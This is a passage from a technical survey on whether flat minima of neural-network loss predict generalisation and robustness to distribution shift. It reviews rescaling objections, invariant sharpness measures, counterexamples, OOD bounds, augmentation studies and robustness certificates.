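For 50,000 examples and weights that have moved a distance of 10, σ = 0.1 gives a divergence of 100/0.02 = 5,000. The logarithm adds only 9, so the square root is about 0.22. With σ = 0.2, the divergence falls to 1,250 and the square root to about 0.11.

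Flatness matters because larger noise usually raises the training error too. If a network still gets only 1% of its training examples wrong at σ = 0.2, its bound is 12%. A sharper network might get 30% wrong at σ = 0.2 and 1% at σ = 0.1, so the better of its two bounds is 23%. Choosing σ after training is allowed and loosens the bound only slightly, since picking from 100 values fixed in advance adds ln 100, or 4.6, to the divergence. The network has to tolerate a lot of noise. With a million weights, noise of 0.1 per weight moves the network a distance of 100, ten times as far as training did.

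A bound of this kind cannot rank the two networks, because their true error rates could be 10% and 3%, in the opposite order to their bounds, without contradicting the theorem. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the VC dimension, an older measure of complexity, appears in upper bounds on error, yet in practice networks with higher values typically generalise better. The bound also applies to the noisy network, and the trained network without noise may do better or worse. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) gives a related theorem based on the training loss throughout a neighbourhood of the weights, and uses it to motivate a training method, SAM.

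### Making the same function sharp

The strongest objection to using sharpness as a predictor of generalisation comes from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, by Laurent Dinh and colleagues (2017). Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. So in a network with one hidden layer, multiplying all the first-layer weights by α and dividing all the second-layer weights by α leaves every prediction unchanged.

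The rescaling divides second derivatives within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the second layer by α². With α = 0.1, curvature in the first layer rises a hundredfold. Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian can be rescaled into an equivalent minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds any chosen number, and the trace rises with it. They also show that rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once in deeper networks.

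Rescaling can also inflate sharpness when it is measured as the largest increase in loss within a fixed radius. If the first layer is shrunk until its norm is less than the radius, the neighbourhood includes a network whose first layer is zero, which gives the same output for every input. Measuring flatness by volume makes all minima equally flat, because the set of equivalent weights stretches to infinity and the connected region of nearly constant loss around every minimum therefore has infinite volume. Dinh and colleagues did not find a similar failure for the version of sharpness that Keskar and colleagues computed in a random subspace.

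The rescaling objection applies to sharpness measured directly at the weights a training run produces, but not to PAC-Bayes bounds. The KL divergence stays the same if the prior and the posterior are rescaled in the same way, and the bound holds for every posterior at once, so one can rescale the weights to a flatter equivalent before adding noise.

*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) replies that the same rescaling can make the gradient arbitrarily large and turn it almost entirely towards one layer, yet gradient descent works well. In practice, the parametrisation stays fixed during training. This fairly answers the claim that sharpness could never influence training. But gradient descent only requires the gradient to lead downhill from the current weights, whereas a sharpness measure must be comparable across separate runs, whose weights may have settled at different scales.

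### Measures that survive rescaling

Several researchers have redefined sharpness so that equivalent networks get the same value. The table lists their measures, where H is the Hessian of the loss and a subscript l restricts a quantity to one layer.

| Measure | Formula | Changes that leave it alone | Changes that can still alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive sharpness (average case, small radius) | (ρ²/2) Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ | any function-preserving factors on individual weights | rotations that mix weights |
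| Layer flatness | ‖w_l‖² λmax(H_l) | one factor per layer | factors on single neurons |
| Relative flatness | Σ (w_s · w_t) tr(H_st), over pairs of neurons s, t in a layer | most factors on single neurons | factors on neurons in the layer just before |
| Fisher–Rao norm | wᵀFw | function-preserving rescaling | rescaling the outputs |
| Riemannian trace | tr(G⁻¹H) | changes of coordinates | moving to an equivalent network, unless G has the same symmetry |
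| Quotient flatness | trace of the Hessian after merging equivalent networks | every symmetry merged | the choice of distance on the merged space |

Adaptive sharpness works because scaling up a weight scales up its permitted perturbation by the same factor. In the two-weight network, the sum in the formula is u² · 2v² + v² · 2u², which equals 4 at every minimum. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that adaptive sharpness is also invariant to the scale symmetries of modern image networks, though only approximately for networks that use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. It remains sensitive to the overall scale of a classifier's outputs. Enlarging the weights of a classifier with no training errors can keep lowering both its cross-entropy loss and its adaptive sharpness, so the researchers also compute a version that first normalises the outputs.

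*A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have symmetries of another sort. A transformer compares two pieces of text through the product of a query and a key. If both are the vector (1, 0), their product is 1, and rotating both by 45 degrees leaves it at 1. With squared error and a target of 1, however, the rotation lowers the sum in the adaptive formula from 4 to 2.

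*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced layer flatness and a version for single neurons. Multiplying a layer by λ divides its curvature by λ² and multiplies its squared length by λ², so their product stays fixed. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) refines the idea and identifies the one exception in the table.

The Fisher–Rao norm, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2019, is computed from the weights w and the Fisher information F. For squared error, F is the average over inputs of the outer product of the output's gradient with itself. In a ReLU network with k layers and no biases (constants added to a unit's input), multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by cᵏ, so wᵀFw, the square of the norm, is k² times the average squared output. The norm is therefore unchanged by any rescaling of the weights that preserves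 the outputs. But when computed on the training inputs, it is also identical for all such k-layer networks that fit the labels exactly, so it cannot rank them.

Riemannian geometry measures distances in weight space using a matrix G that can vary from point to point. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) shows that, at a minimum, the trace, determinant and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian of the loss, do not depend on the coordinates, provided that G changes along with them. If we express a weight in units a hundred times smaller, the curvature and the matching entry of G both fall by a factor of 10,000, so their ratio stays the same.

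A sharpness measure that is independent of coordinates can still differ between networks that compute the same function, because the rescaling in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* can also move a network between two points in the same coordinates. With the ordinary Euclidean metric, G is the identity, and the two minima u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 keep their sharpness values of 4 and 200.02. To make these values equal, the metric must have the same rescaling symmetry. A metric with diagonal entries 1/u² and 1/v² has it, and gives adaptive sharpness. Jacobsen and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Monge SAM*, instead take the metric from the loss surface, so that distance is measured along the surface. At a minimum the surface is level, so this metric reduces to the Euclidean one. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* proves that its own Riemannian measure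 is unchanged by function-preserving reparametrisations.

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all equivalent networks as a single point and measures curvature in the resulting smaller space. For squared error and an exact fit, this quotient flatness is the average squared length of the output's gradient in that space. SGD is considered stable at such a point if one step does not increase the expected squared distance from it. Miyagawa proves that if SGD with batch size B and learning rate η is stable there, the flatness value is at most 2B/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20 for batches of one and 300 for batches of 15, so larger batches allow sharper solutions. In a test on a ten-neuron network with 25 examples, the limit held for all 11 stable combinations of batch size and learning rate.

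The step from there to low test error uses a limit on how steeply the output changes with the input, and it assumes that new inputs lie close to training inputs. That assumption is hard to satisfy if the inputs vary in many independent ways. In a ten-dimensional unit cube, for example, it takes 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, training examples to ensure that every point is within 0.1 of one of them in every coordinate.

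Invariance alone does not make a measure informative. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, divide the eigenvalues of a layer's Hessian by their sum and use Rényi entropy to measure how evenly the resulting shares are spread. Rescaling whole layers does not change these shares, but rescaling single neurons can turn eigenvalues of 1 and 1 into 100 and 0.01. One of their bounds has the form of the PAC-Bayes bound above, with a constant C minus half the entropy in place of the divergence. For a layer of a million weights, the entropy is at most ln(10⁶), about 13.8. With 50,000 examples, going from the most uneven spectrum to a perfectly even one therefore lowers the bound by at most half a percentage point. C also has to depend on the overall scale of the curvature, because the proof compares the volume of a fixed ball with that of a low-loss region that shrinks as curvature grows.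 The theorem therefore does little to explain any correlation between Rényi sharpness and test error.

### Two invariant measures with opposite rankings

Andriushchenko and colleagues use a simple model, the diagonal linear network, to ask whether any invariant measure could be right for all data. The network has two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, for each input. It multiplies each input by βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ and predicts the sum of the results. Under squared error, the curvature along uᵢ is proportional to vᵢ² and the curvature along vᵢ to uᵢ².

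If we scale the perturbation of uᵢ by √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) and that of vᵢ by √(|vᵢ|/|uᵢ|), both curvatures become |uᵢvᵢ| = |βᵢ|. Up to a constant, average-case sharpness is then the sum of the |βᵢ|, which is the L1 norm of the predictor, and worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|, which is the maximum norm. Both measures depend only on the function the network computes, but they can still rank predictors differently.

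Suppose there are two training examples with three inputs each. The first has inputs (1, 0, 0.6) and label 0.6, and the second has inputs (0, 1, 0.8) and label 0.8. Two predictors that fit both exactly are:

| Predictor β | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Prediction for the new input (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

The first predictor is flatter on average, but the second is flatter in the worst case. A small L1 norm is a good sign if only a few inputs matter, while a small maximum norm is the better guide if many inputs matter about equally. The training examples don't show which case holds. Standard adaptive sharpness scales each perturbation by the weight itself, which would give two more candidate measures, the sum and the maximum of the squares βᵢ².

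The derivation has a flaw that does not affect this conclusion. It assumes that the input features are uncorrelated and of equal scale (XᵀX = I, where X is the matrix of training inputs with one column per feature). This is impossible when there are fewer examples than features, which is the case where many predictors fit the training data. The L1 formula still holds because it requires only that the columns have length one, but the maximum-norm formula requires the columns a predictor uses to be perpendicular. The example above meets this requirement because the first predictor uses one column and the second uses two perpendicular ones.

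They also trained 200 diagonal networks on a problem with 200 inputs, 90% of them irrelevant. Average-case adaptive sharpness tracked the L1 norm closely and predicted test loss better than the ordinary trace did. Even with the right measure for the data, Kendall's tau was only about 0.8. The worst-case measure could rank the networks in the opposite order.

### Flat networks that memorise

Even if flatness does not correlate with generalisation across all networks, the flattest networks might still generalise. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, show that whether they do depends on small details of the architecture. In their problem, every input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

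For two-layer ReLU networks without biases, every flattest network that fits the data provably generalises, with an error of roughly d/n or less. The proof uses a norm that multiplies the length of each hidden unit's incoming weights by the size of its outgoing weight, then sums over the units. This sum is small for the flattest networks, which limits how complicated the function can be.

The claim fails when the first layer has biases. A unit that computes the ReLU of (xᵢ · x) − (d − 1) outputs 1 at the training input xᵢ and 0 at every other input, because flipping even one coordinate lowers the product by 2. A network with one such unit per training example memorises the training data and outputs zero everywhere else. With d = 30 and 100 examples, it is right on about one input in ten million.

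No network can be flatter, as a short calculation shows. At an exact fit, the trace is proportional to the average squared length of the output's gradient. At each input, an active unit with output h and outgoing weight a adds (d + 1)a² + h² to the squared length, which is at least 2√(d + 1) · |a|h. The products |a|h must sum to at least 1 because the output must match a label of size 1. The squared length is therefore at least 2√(d + 1) at every example, or about 11.1 for d = 30. The memorising network reaches this minimum once its weights are rescaled so that h = √(d + 1) · |a|.

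So does a network with four units, each responding to one combination of signs in the first two coordinates, and it is right on every input. The trace does not distinguish the two networks, but the norm described above does, at about 5.7 for the four-unit network and about 548 for the one that memorises. The trace does not depend on how steep a unit is or how rarely it switches on, as long as its output on the training examples stays moderate.

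Wen and colleagues found that the network with biases generalised poorly when trained with SAM on single examples. The same training produced good generalisation in a network with a simplified form of layer normalisation, which rescales each example's hidden signals to a standard length. Some of the flattest networks of this second kind also generalise badly, so something besides low sharpness must have led training to one that generalises well.

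Flatness also has limits when the inputs are less artificial than the corners of a cube. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds for two-layer ReLU networks fitting functions of several continuous input variables. Flat solutions do generalise in this setting, but the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of variables. The bad cases again involve units with large weights that rarely switch on.

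### Random inputs and the flattest networks

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They study a multi-index model, in which the labels depend on the inputs through only a few directions. The inputs are Gaussian, and there are as many training examples as input dimensions. The network has two layers, no biases and more hidden units than training examples.

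For a ReLU network in which every hidden unit's incoming weight vector has length one, the lowest trace that rescaling can reach is about √d times the sum of the sizes of the outgoing weights. That sum is the norm that appears in the bias-free theorem of Wen and colleagues. If a network fits the training data with hidden units that point away from the relevant directions, its trace is at least about √n times the smallest possible, even after the best rescaling. With 10,000 training examples, that factor is about 100.

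This answers part of the objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* that rescaling can make a good network arbitrarily sharp, because rescaling cannot make these bad networks as flat as the flattest networks.

Under a second, stronger theorem, every network close enough to the minimum trace generalises, with an error that shrinks as n grows. The theorem requires almost noiseless labels. With 10,000 examples, 20,000 hidden units and typical labels of size 1, the noise's standard deviation must be below about 0.00007, up to a constant factor.

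The proof sketch also assumes that, for each hidden unit, an average over the training examples is close to its expected value. That is safe for weights fixed in advance, but training fits the weights to the examples. For example, suppose a single ReLU unit generated the labels. About half the labels are then zero, and those examples only require a fitted unit to output zero. The other half give d/2 equations for d weights, so many weight vectors of length one fit perfectly. Any of them, split into equal copies, meets the theorem's condition for being flattest. The theorem seems to need a further assumption, for instance that the hidden units are spread out.

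Vardhan and colleagues set aside the memorising counterexample because it needs every training input to be a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. They claim that Gaussian inputs are unlikely to satisfy this, but they are likely to when there are as many examples as dimensions. Three random points in ordinary space form a triangle with a point at each corner, and d random points in d dimensions are likewise all corners of their convex hull. A unit with a bias can therefore switch on at a single Gaussian training input and stay off for almost every new one. The calculation in the previous section then applies with little change, and the memorising network is again among the flattest. Vardhan and colleagues state that their theorems extend to networks with biases, but this seems to hold only under conditions that exclude such units.

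Their experiments used 100 input dimensions, 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units. They fixed the hidden units at a chosen degree of alignment with the relevant directions, then solved for the flattest outgoing weights. For labels that depend on a single direction, the flattest solution generalised for every activation function covered by the theory except ReLU. For sums over five directions, it generalised in all cases.

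### Can flatness be a cause?

In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, Bennett (2026) draws a much broader conclusion from rescaling, arguing that the geometry of weight space cannot cause anything because one can inflate the Hessian a hundredfold without changing a prediction. Bennett instead proposes "weakness", the number of possible continuations compatible with what a network has learned. Weakness depends on what the network does, not on how its weights encode it.

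Rescaling a trained network's weights can change some measures of its sharpness without changing the function it computes. Test error depends only on that function, so changing the sharpness alone has no effect on it. But training changes the function. Under a given parametrisation, the noise and step size of SGD may favour flat regions and so influence which function the network ends up computing. Rescaling a finished network provides no evidence about whether this happens. The rescaling argument also does not apply to measures such as adaptive sharpness, which rescaling cannot inflate.

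Bennett's second argument is that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data is a confounder. Bennett infers this from MNIST, where an effect of batch size on generalisation shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 training examples to 0.02% with 60,000. But a real cause can also lose predictive power as the amount of data grows. For example, a good initial guess improves a forecast made from ten observations but makes almost no difference after ten thousand. Fan and colleagues would also predict some dependence on the amount of data, since they found that additional data changes which minima occupy a large volume.

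Across 100 networks with the same architecture and training, weakness had a correlation with generalisation of 0.374 on MNIST and 0.384 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.226 on MNIST. If higher generalisation values mean better performance, flatter networks did somewhat better, as the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. Weakness was the better predictor on MNIST, but it accounted for only about 14% of the variation in generalisation.

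Bennett also proves that preferring weakness gives the best worst-case guarantee when future demands are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them does not change their probabilities. The guarantee relies heavily on this assumption, because without some such symmetry, counting compatible continuations gives likely and very unlikely ones the same weight. Photographs and handwriting are far from symmetric in this way. Weakness also depends on the language used to list the continuations, so it is ambiguous in a similar way to sharpness, which depends on the choice of encoding.

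## What theory proves about flatness and changed inputs

Bounds on ordinary generalisation do not apply directly to changed inputs, because flatness describes how the loss changes when the weights change, while a distribution shift changes only the inputs.

### Trading an input change for a weight change

A network's first layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W. If the input changes by d, the layer's output changes by Wd. The weight change

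ΔW = (Wd)xᵀ / |x|²

has the same effect at x, because xᵀx = |x|² and so ΔW x = Wd. The later layers receive the same numbers either way. Suppose that |x| = 10, |d| = 1 and W has norm 2, meaning that it at most doubles the length of a vector. Then Wd has length at most 2, and ΔW has norm at most 2/10 = 0.2. If the loss on this example stays low under every weight change of that size, it also stays low under every input change of length 1.

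Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, also convert input changes into equivalent weight changes, here at the last layer. A deep classifier turns its input into a list of features, and the last layer multiplies them by weights w to get a score for each class. If the features change at most G times as fast as the input and have length at least r, an input change of length δ corresponds to a change in w of at most Gδ/r times the norm of w. But G can be very large. Ten layers of norm 2 could, at worst, stretch an input change 1,024-fold.

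### One weight change for every input

A weight change can match the effect of an input change for one input at a time, but sharpness measures the effect of a single weight change on all inputs together. Suppose a model has one weight w and two examples, both with input 10. If a shift moves one input to 11 and the other to 9, matching the first requires a w that is 10% larger, and matching the second requires one that is 10% smaller. No single weight change does both. For perpendicular inputs, the required weight changes don't conflict, but they add up. With 100 perpendicular inputs of length 10, the combined change can have norm 2, compared with 0.2 for a single input.

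Some shifts do act on all inputs alike. Dimming every photograph by 10% has the same effect as multiplying W by 0.9. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using the same averaging weights in every photograph, so a single change to W can reproduce it too. Random noise differs from image to image, so in general no single change to W can reproduce it.

Sharpness also concerns the average loss, which can hide large changes on individual examples. If increasing a weight w raises the loss on half the examples and lowers it equally on the rest, the average stays level, but a shift could still move each input in the direction that raises its own loss. The average does limit each example's loss crudely. Since losses are never negative, one example's loss is at most n times the average over n examples. With 50,000 examples and an average of 0.001, one example could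 still have a loss of 50. The average rules out hidden changes completely only if it is exactly zero throughout a region of weight space.

### A bound through algorithmic robustness

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, derived a bound on OOD error that includes sharpness. They divide the space of possible examples, each an input together with its label, into K cells. The robustness constant ε is the largest difference in loss between two points in the same cell. With probability at least 95%,

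loss on shifted data ≤ training loss + M·D + 2ε + 3M√[(2K ln 2 + 2 ln 40) / n],

where M is the largest possible loss and n is the number of training examples. D compares the training set with an equally large sample of shifted data. For each cell, it takes the difference between the shares of the two samples that fall there, then adds up these differences.

A shift that only moves examples within their cells leaves D at zero, and ε covers its effect. Any other shift raises D, however flat the network is. In a synthetic test by Zou and colleagues, a misleading feature agrees with the label in 90% of training examples but only 50% of test examples. If the cells separate agreement from disagreement, D is at least 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Changed labels also count towards D, because an example with a new label usually falls in a different cell. Smaller cells reduce ε but increase K. In the synthetic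 test, K was 1,000 and n was 500, so the square-root term alone is about five times the largest possible loss. Reducing that term to a tenth of the largest possible loss would take about 1.25 million examples.

Sharpness enters through a second theorem. It covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so that training only adjusts the output weights w. Apart from a small correction for wide networks, the theorem gives

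ε ≤ (r²/2)(n′κ + 4Lr/3).

Here κ is the squared length of w times the trace of the Hessian. In each cell, the training example with the highest loss is at most a distance r from a point where the loss is lowest. L is an upper bound on how quickly the loss's curvature with respect to the input changes within a cell. The factor n′, which can be as large as n, comes from moving from an average over the training set to its worst example. The inequality holds only with a certain probability over the random hidden weights. By the formula, this probability is about 0.21 for inputs with 100 coordinates of typical size 1.

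The proof of this second theorem has a serious gap. It bounds how far the highest training loss in a cell lies above the lowest loss there, which limits how much better a new point can do than a training example, but a shift does harm when new points do worse. For example, if a network returns its input, a training example with input 0.5 and label 0.5 has zero squared error. That is already the lowest possible loss in its cell, so r can be arbitrarily small and the formula makes ε practically zero. But if the cell covers inputs and labels from 0 to 1, it also contains the input 1 with label 0, where the loss is 1. This objection doesn't affect the first inequality, but without the second, the first no longer involves sharpness.

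Zou and colleagues illustrate the theory with ridge regression, which fits a linear predictor θ with a penalty of strength β on its squared length. In a version with one weight and all inputs and labels equal to 1, the solution is θ = 1/(1 + β) and the Hessian is 1 + β. Raising β from 0 to 9 makes the Hessian ten times larger, so the solution is sharper by trace and by largest eigenvalue. But θ² becomes 100 times smaller, so κ falls from 1 to 0.1 and the minimum is flatter by that measure.

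In their ridge experiment, a larger penalty gave both lower κ and a smaller rise in test loss as the shift grew. The shift changed the labeling rule but not the input distribution, so it belongs in D, not ε. The one-weight version suggests that the penalty helped by keeping predictions close to zero, which limits the rise in loss when the rule reverses, whatever the shape of the minimum. If the labels flip from 1 to −1, the squared error rises from 0 to 4 for θ = 1, but only from 0.81 to 1.21 for θ = 0.1.

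They also compared trained networks on rotated digits, tissue slides from an unseen hospital and pictures in unseen styles. Sharper networks tended to have lower OOD accuracy in all three. On the slides and pictures, the networks differed in training settings as well as random seeds, so the settings may have affected both sharpness and accuracy.

### Augmentation and flat minima

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, with their labels unchanged. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2026), Yoo and Yoon used the correspondence between weight changes and input changes to argue that augmentation leads to flatter minima. This is easier to justify than inferring robustness from flatness, because a single weight change acts like a different small input change at each example, and a network that fits every nearby input already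 tolerates all of these changes.

The Proximal-Support Augmentation condition requires an augmentation to have a positive probability density at every point within some distance γ of the original input. If the augmentation meets this condition and the network has zero loss on the augmented data, the loss on the original examples also stays at zero for weight changes up to about γs/t. Here s is the slowest rate at which the output responds to an input change, and t is the fastest rate at which it responds to a weight change, both taken at the example where s/t is smallest. The argument assumes the network is roughly linear over these distances.

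In the two-weight network, this radius can differ between minima that compute the same function. For an input of 1, s is 1 and t is √(u² + v²), so the radius is about 0.71γ at u = v = 1 and 0.10γ at u = 10, v = 0.1.

In their flatness theorem, Yoo and Yoon prove that the least flat network that fits the augmented data is at least as flat as the least flat one that fits the original data. If we measure flatness on the original data in both cases, this follows because every network that fits the augmented data also fits the original data. For ReLU networks with unbounded weights, the comparison is uninformative because rescaling can make networks in both groups arbitrarily sharp. The theorem also doesn't establish which of the fitting networks training will find.

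A final theorem bounds the loss on shifted data by the sum of the loss on the augmented data, half a measure of the distance between the two distributions, and a complexity term that shrinks as the flat radius grows. Augmentation does not reduce the distance term. The complexity term contains the logarithm of the number of small regions needed to cover weight space. It exceeds 10 with a million weights, 50,000 examples and a weight space 1,000 times wider than the flat radius, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

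Their experiments on CIFAR-10 used five existing augmentation methods. AugMix and PixMix blend images, RandAugment applies randomly chosen edits, and DeepAug and StyleAug redraw each image with another network. They measured the share of augmented images within a small distance of the original to judge how well each method meets the condition. The table also gives the error on corrupted images from CIFAR-10-C and two of their flatness measures, where lower values mean a flatter loss landscape. One of these, LPF, is based on the average loss under random weight noise.

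| Augmentation | Share within distance 0.5 | LPF | PAC-Bayes measure | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.43 | 168.8 | 30.54% |
| AugMix | 9.59% | 0.54 | 117.2 | 15.24% |
| RandAugment | 3.91% | 0.45 | 110.8 | 19.65% |
| PixMix | 0.15% | 0.37 | 102.9 | 10.60% |
| DeepAug | 0.01% | 0.72 | 67.7 | 31.92% |
| StyleAug | 0.00% | 1.13 | 122.8 | 30.50% |

Yoo and Yoon conclude that methods that produce more images near the original are more robust. The split between the first three methods and the last two fits this, but PixMix had the lowest error even though its share of nearby images was only a sixty-fourth of AugMix's. The share of images within a given distance is also a weak test of the condition, which requires coverage in every direction. Adding Gaussian noise to every pixel would meet the condition exactly, while a few random edits probably reach only a small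 part of the surrounding space.

The flatness measures also disagree. LPF was lowest for the three robust methods, but by the PAC-Bayes measure the flattest network was the one trained with DeepAug, which was slightly less robust than the one trained without augmentation.

### When the training domains disagree

With data from several domains, such as photographs and drawings, each domain has its own loss landscape. Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, argue that a low average curvature is not enough if the domains' gradients pull the weights in different directions. They consider K training domains drawn at random from a larger population of domains, and add random noise of standard deviation σ to the trained weights. Up to smaller terms, the expected loss over the whole population exceeds the best achievable by

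tr(H⁻¹Σ)/(2K) + σ² tr(H)/2,

where H is the Hessian of the average loss and Σ is the covariance of the domains' gradients, both taken at the best weights. The Hessian appears inverted in the first term but not in the second, so the two terms favour opposite curvatures.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and each domain's loss is aw²/2 + bw, where b varies between domains with mean 0 and variance 1. Each domain's minimum is at w = −b/a, so the minima are far apart when the curvature a is low. For K = 4 and σ = 0.1, the terms are as follows.

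| Curvature a | Disagreement term | Curvature term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 0.00005 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.00125 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The flattest of the three landscapes does much worse than the other two. The same effect appeared in the two-weight network, where changing the correct output moved the valley floor farther near the flat minimum than near sharper ones.

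Ballas and Diou conclude that a method that targets only one of the two terms cannot guarantee a low excess loss. The argument for flatness depends on the added noise, which they justify as, for example, noise from the optimiser. Without that noise, σ is zero, the second term vanishes, and flatness has no benefit in the formula. Their counterexample, like the table, compares different learning problems, whereas a training method can only affect which minimum of a given problem is reached. The formula also holds only if all the eigenvalues of H are positive, so it excludes minima like those of the two-weight network, where the loss is constant along the valley floor.

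This theory assumes that the test domains come from the same population as the training domains. A network trained on data from several hospitals and used in another hospital from that population would fit this assumption, but one used with an unrelated kind of scanner might not.

### Flat, confident and wrong

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to cause an error. Walter and colleagues asked whether flat minima protect against such changes, and derived an exact formula for a sharpness measure at the last layer. For one example and cross-entropy loss, it is

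κ = ‖w‖² · |φ|² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where φ is the list of features and pⱼ is the probability the network gives to class j. The last factor is small whenever the network is confident. The correct label does not appear anywhere in the formula, so a confident mistake can have the same sharpness as a confident correct answer.

With two classes, the loss depends only on the margin, which is the right class's score minus the wrong one's. The table gives the loss at three margins, along with its slope and curvature with respect to the margin.

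| Margin | Probability of right class | Loss | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.0009 | −0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| −7 | 0.0009 | 7.0 | −0.999 | 0.0009 |

Walter and colleagues saw this pattern when they attacked an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. As the attack altered an image step by step, the sharpness of the loss at that image rose to a peak at the boundary between two classes, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept growing. They call the region beyond the boundary the "Uncanny Valley" and describe its gradients as nearly vanishing. For the loss on the correct label, however, the table shows that only the curvature vanishes. The slope is close to its steepest, so the loss rises in a nearly straight line rather than forming a valley.

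The same thing can happen without an attacker, far from the training data. Suppose a classifier has one weight, equal to 2, and its score for class A over class B is 2x. At a training input x = 1 from class A, it gives A a probability of 0.88, and the loss has a curvature of 0.105 with respect to the weight. If a shift then produces class B examples at x = 5, the classifier gives A a probability of 0.99995 and the loss is 10, but the curvature is 0.0011, about 90 times lower. The loss is flat at the new input because the score grows with distance from the decision boundary, whether or not the prediction is right. Sharpness measured on the training set does not include the new input.

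In another experiment they multiplied the last layer of the trained network by factors from 0.25 to 50, and followed the loss as an attack moved each image in 25 small steps. With small factors the loss rose steadily from the start, while with the largest it stayed almost constant up to a certain point and then rose sharply. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number does not change which one is highest, so all these networks gave the same answers at every step, and the wider flat regions prevented no errors.

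### A robustness certificate that fails

Walter and colleagues also turn their sharpness measure into a certificate, a distance within which no input change can raise the loss by more than a chosen amount. They expand the loss as a function of the weight change equivalent to the input change, which gives a slope term, a curvature term and a remainder. At a minimum of the loss, they drop the slope term, so the bound depends mainly on sharpness.

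Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, showed that this step is invalid. Training minimises the average loss, so the slopes of the individual examples' losses cancel at the minimum, but each slope need not be zero. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all with input 1, two from class A and one from class B. The best classifier gives A a probability of 2/3. If the input of a class A example moves from 1 to 0.99, its loss rises by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the certificate's formula allows. For a permitted rise of 0.0001, the formula certifies every input change up to 0.0299, although a change of 0.01 raises the loss by about 23 times the permitted amount.

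The repaired bound keeps the slope. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and R is the greatest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes, then a feature change of length δ raises the loss by at most

|g|δ + R²δ²/8.

In the counterexample, this gives a certified distance of about 0.00043, roughly 1/70 of the original. Converting a distance in feature space into one in input space still requires a limit on how fast the features change with the input.

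Opazo tested the missing term on five networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 test images and moving the features in the direction that raised the loss fastest. For changes of 0.1% of the features' length, the actual rise exceeded the curvature term for every image in every network, and the slope term was typically about 10.6 times the curvature term. At 1%, the slope and curvature terms were about equal. So for small shifts, the slope of the loss at each example matters more than the curvature that sharpness measures. The repaired bound held in every case, but it loosened as the changes grew, from 1.04 times the actual rise for the smallest changes to 38 times at 1%.

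The measure has another defect, similar to the rescaling problem. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can make the measure arbitrarily large. Subtracting the average weight vector from each class's weights removes this ambiguity but does not restore the missing slope.

Another approach is to include the input changes in the loss whose flatness is measured. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, study the flatness of the loss on adversarially altered images, for networks trained to resist such attacks. They ask whether robustness learned on the training images carries over to new ones, which is closer to ordinary generalisation. This approach does not require flatness on unaltered images to imply robustness to altered ones.

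## Comparing many trained classifiers under distribution shift

Theory allows that flat minima could help under distribution shift, but does not show that they do. Researchers can test this more directly by collecting many trained networks, measuring the sharpness of each on its training data, and checking whether the flatter ones make fewer errors on shifted data. The first large comparisons of this kind used ordinary test data, and researchers first argued about how to score the comparisons in that setting.

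### Thousands of small image networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven training settings with three values each. They stopped each run when the training loss reached about 0.01, so that all the networks fitted the training images about equally well. They then compared about 40 measures with the generalisation gap.

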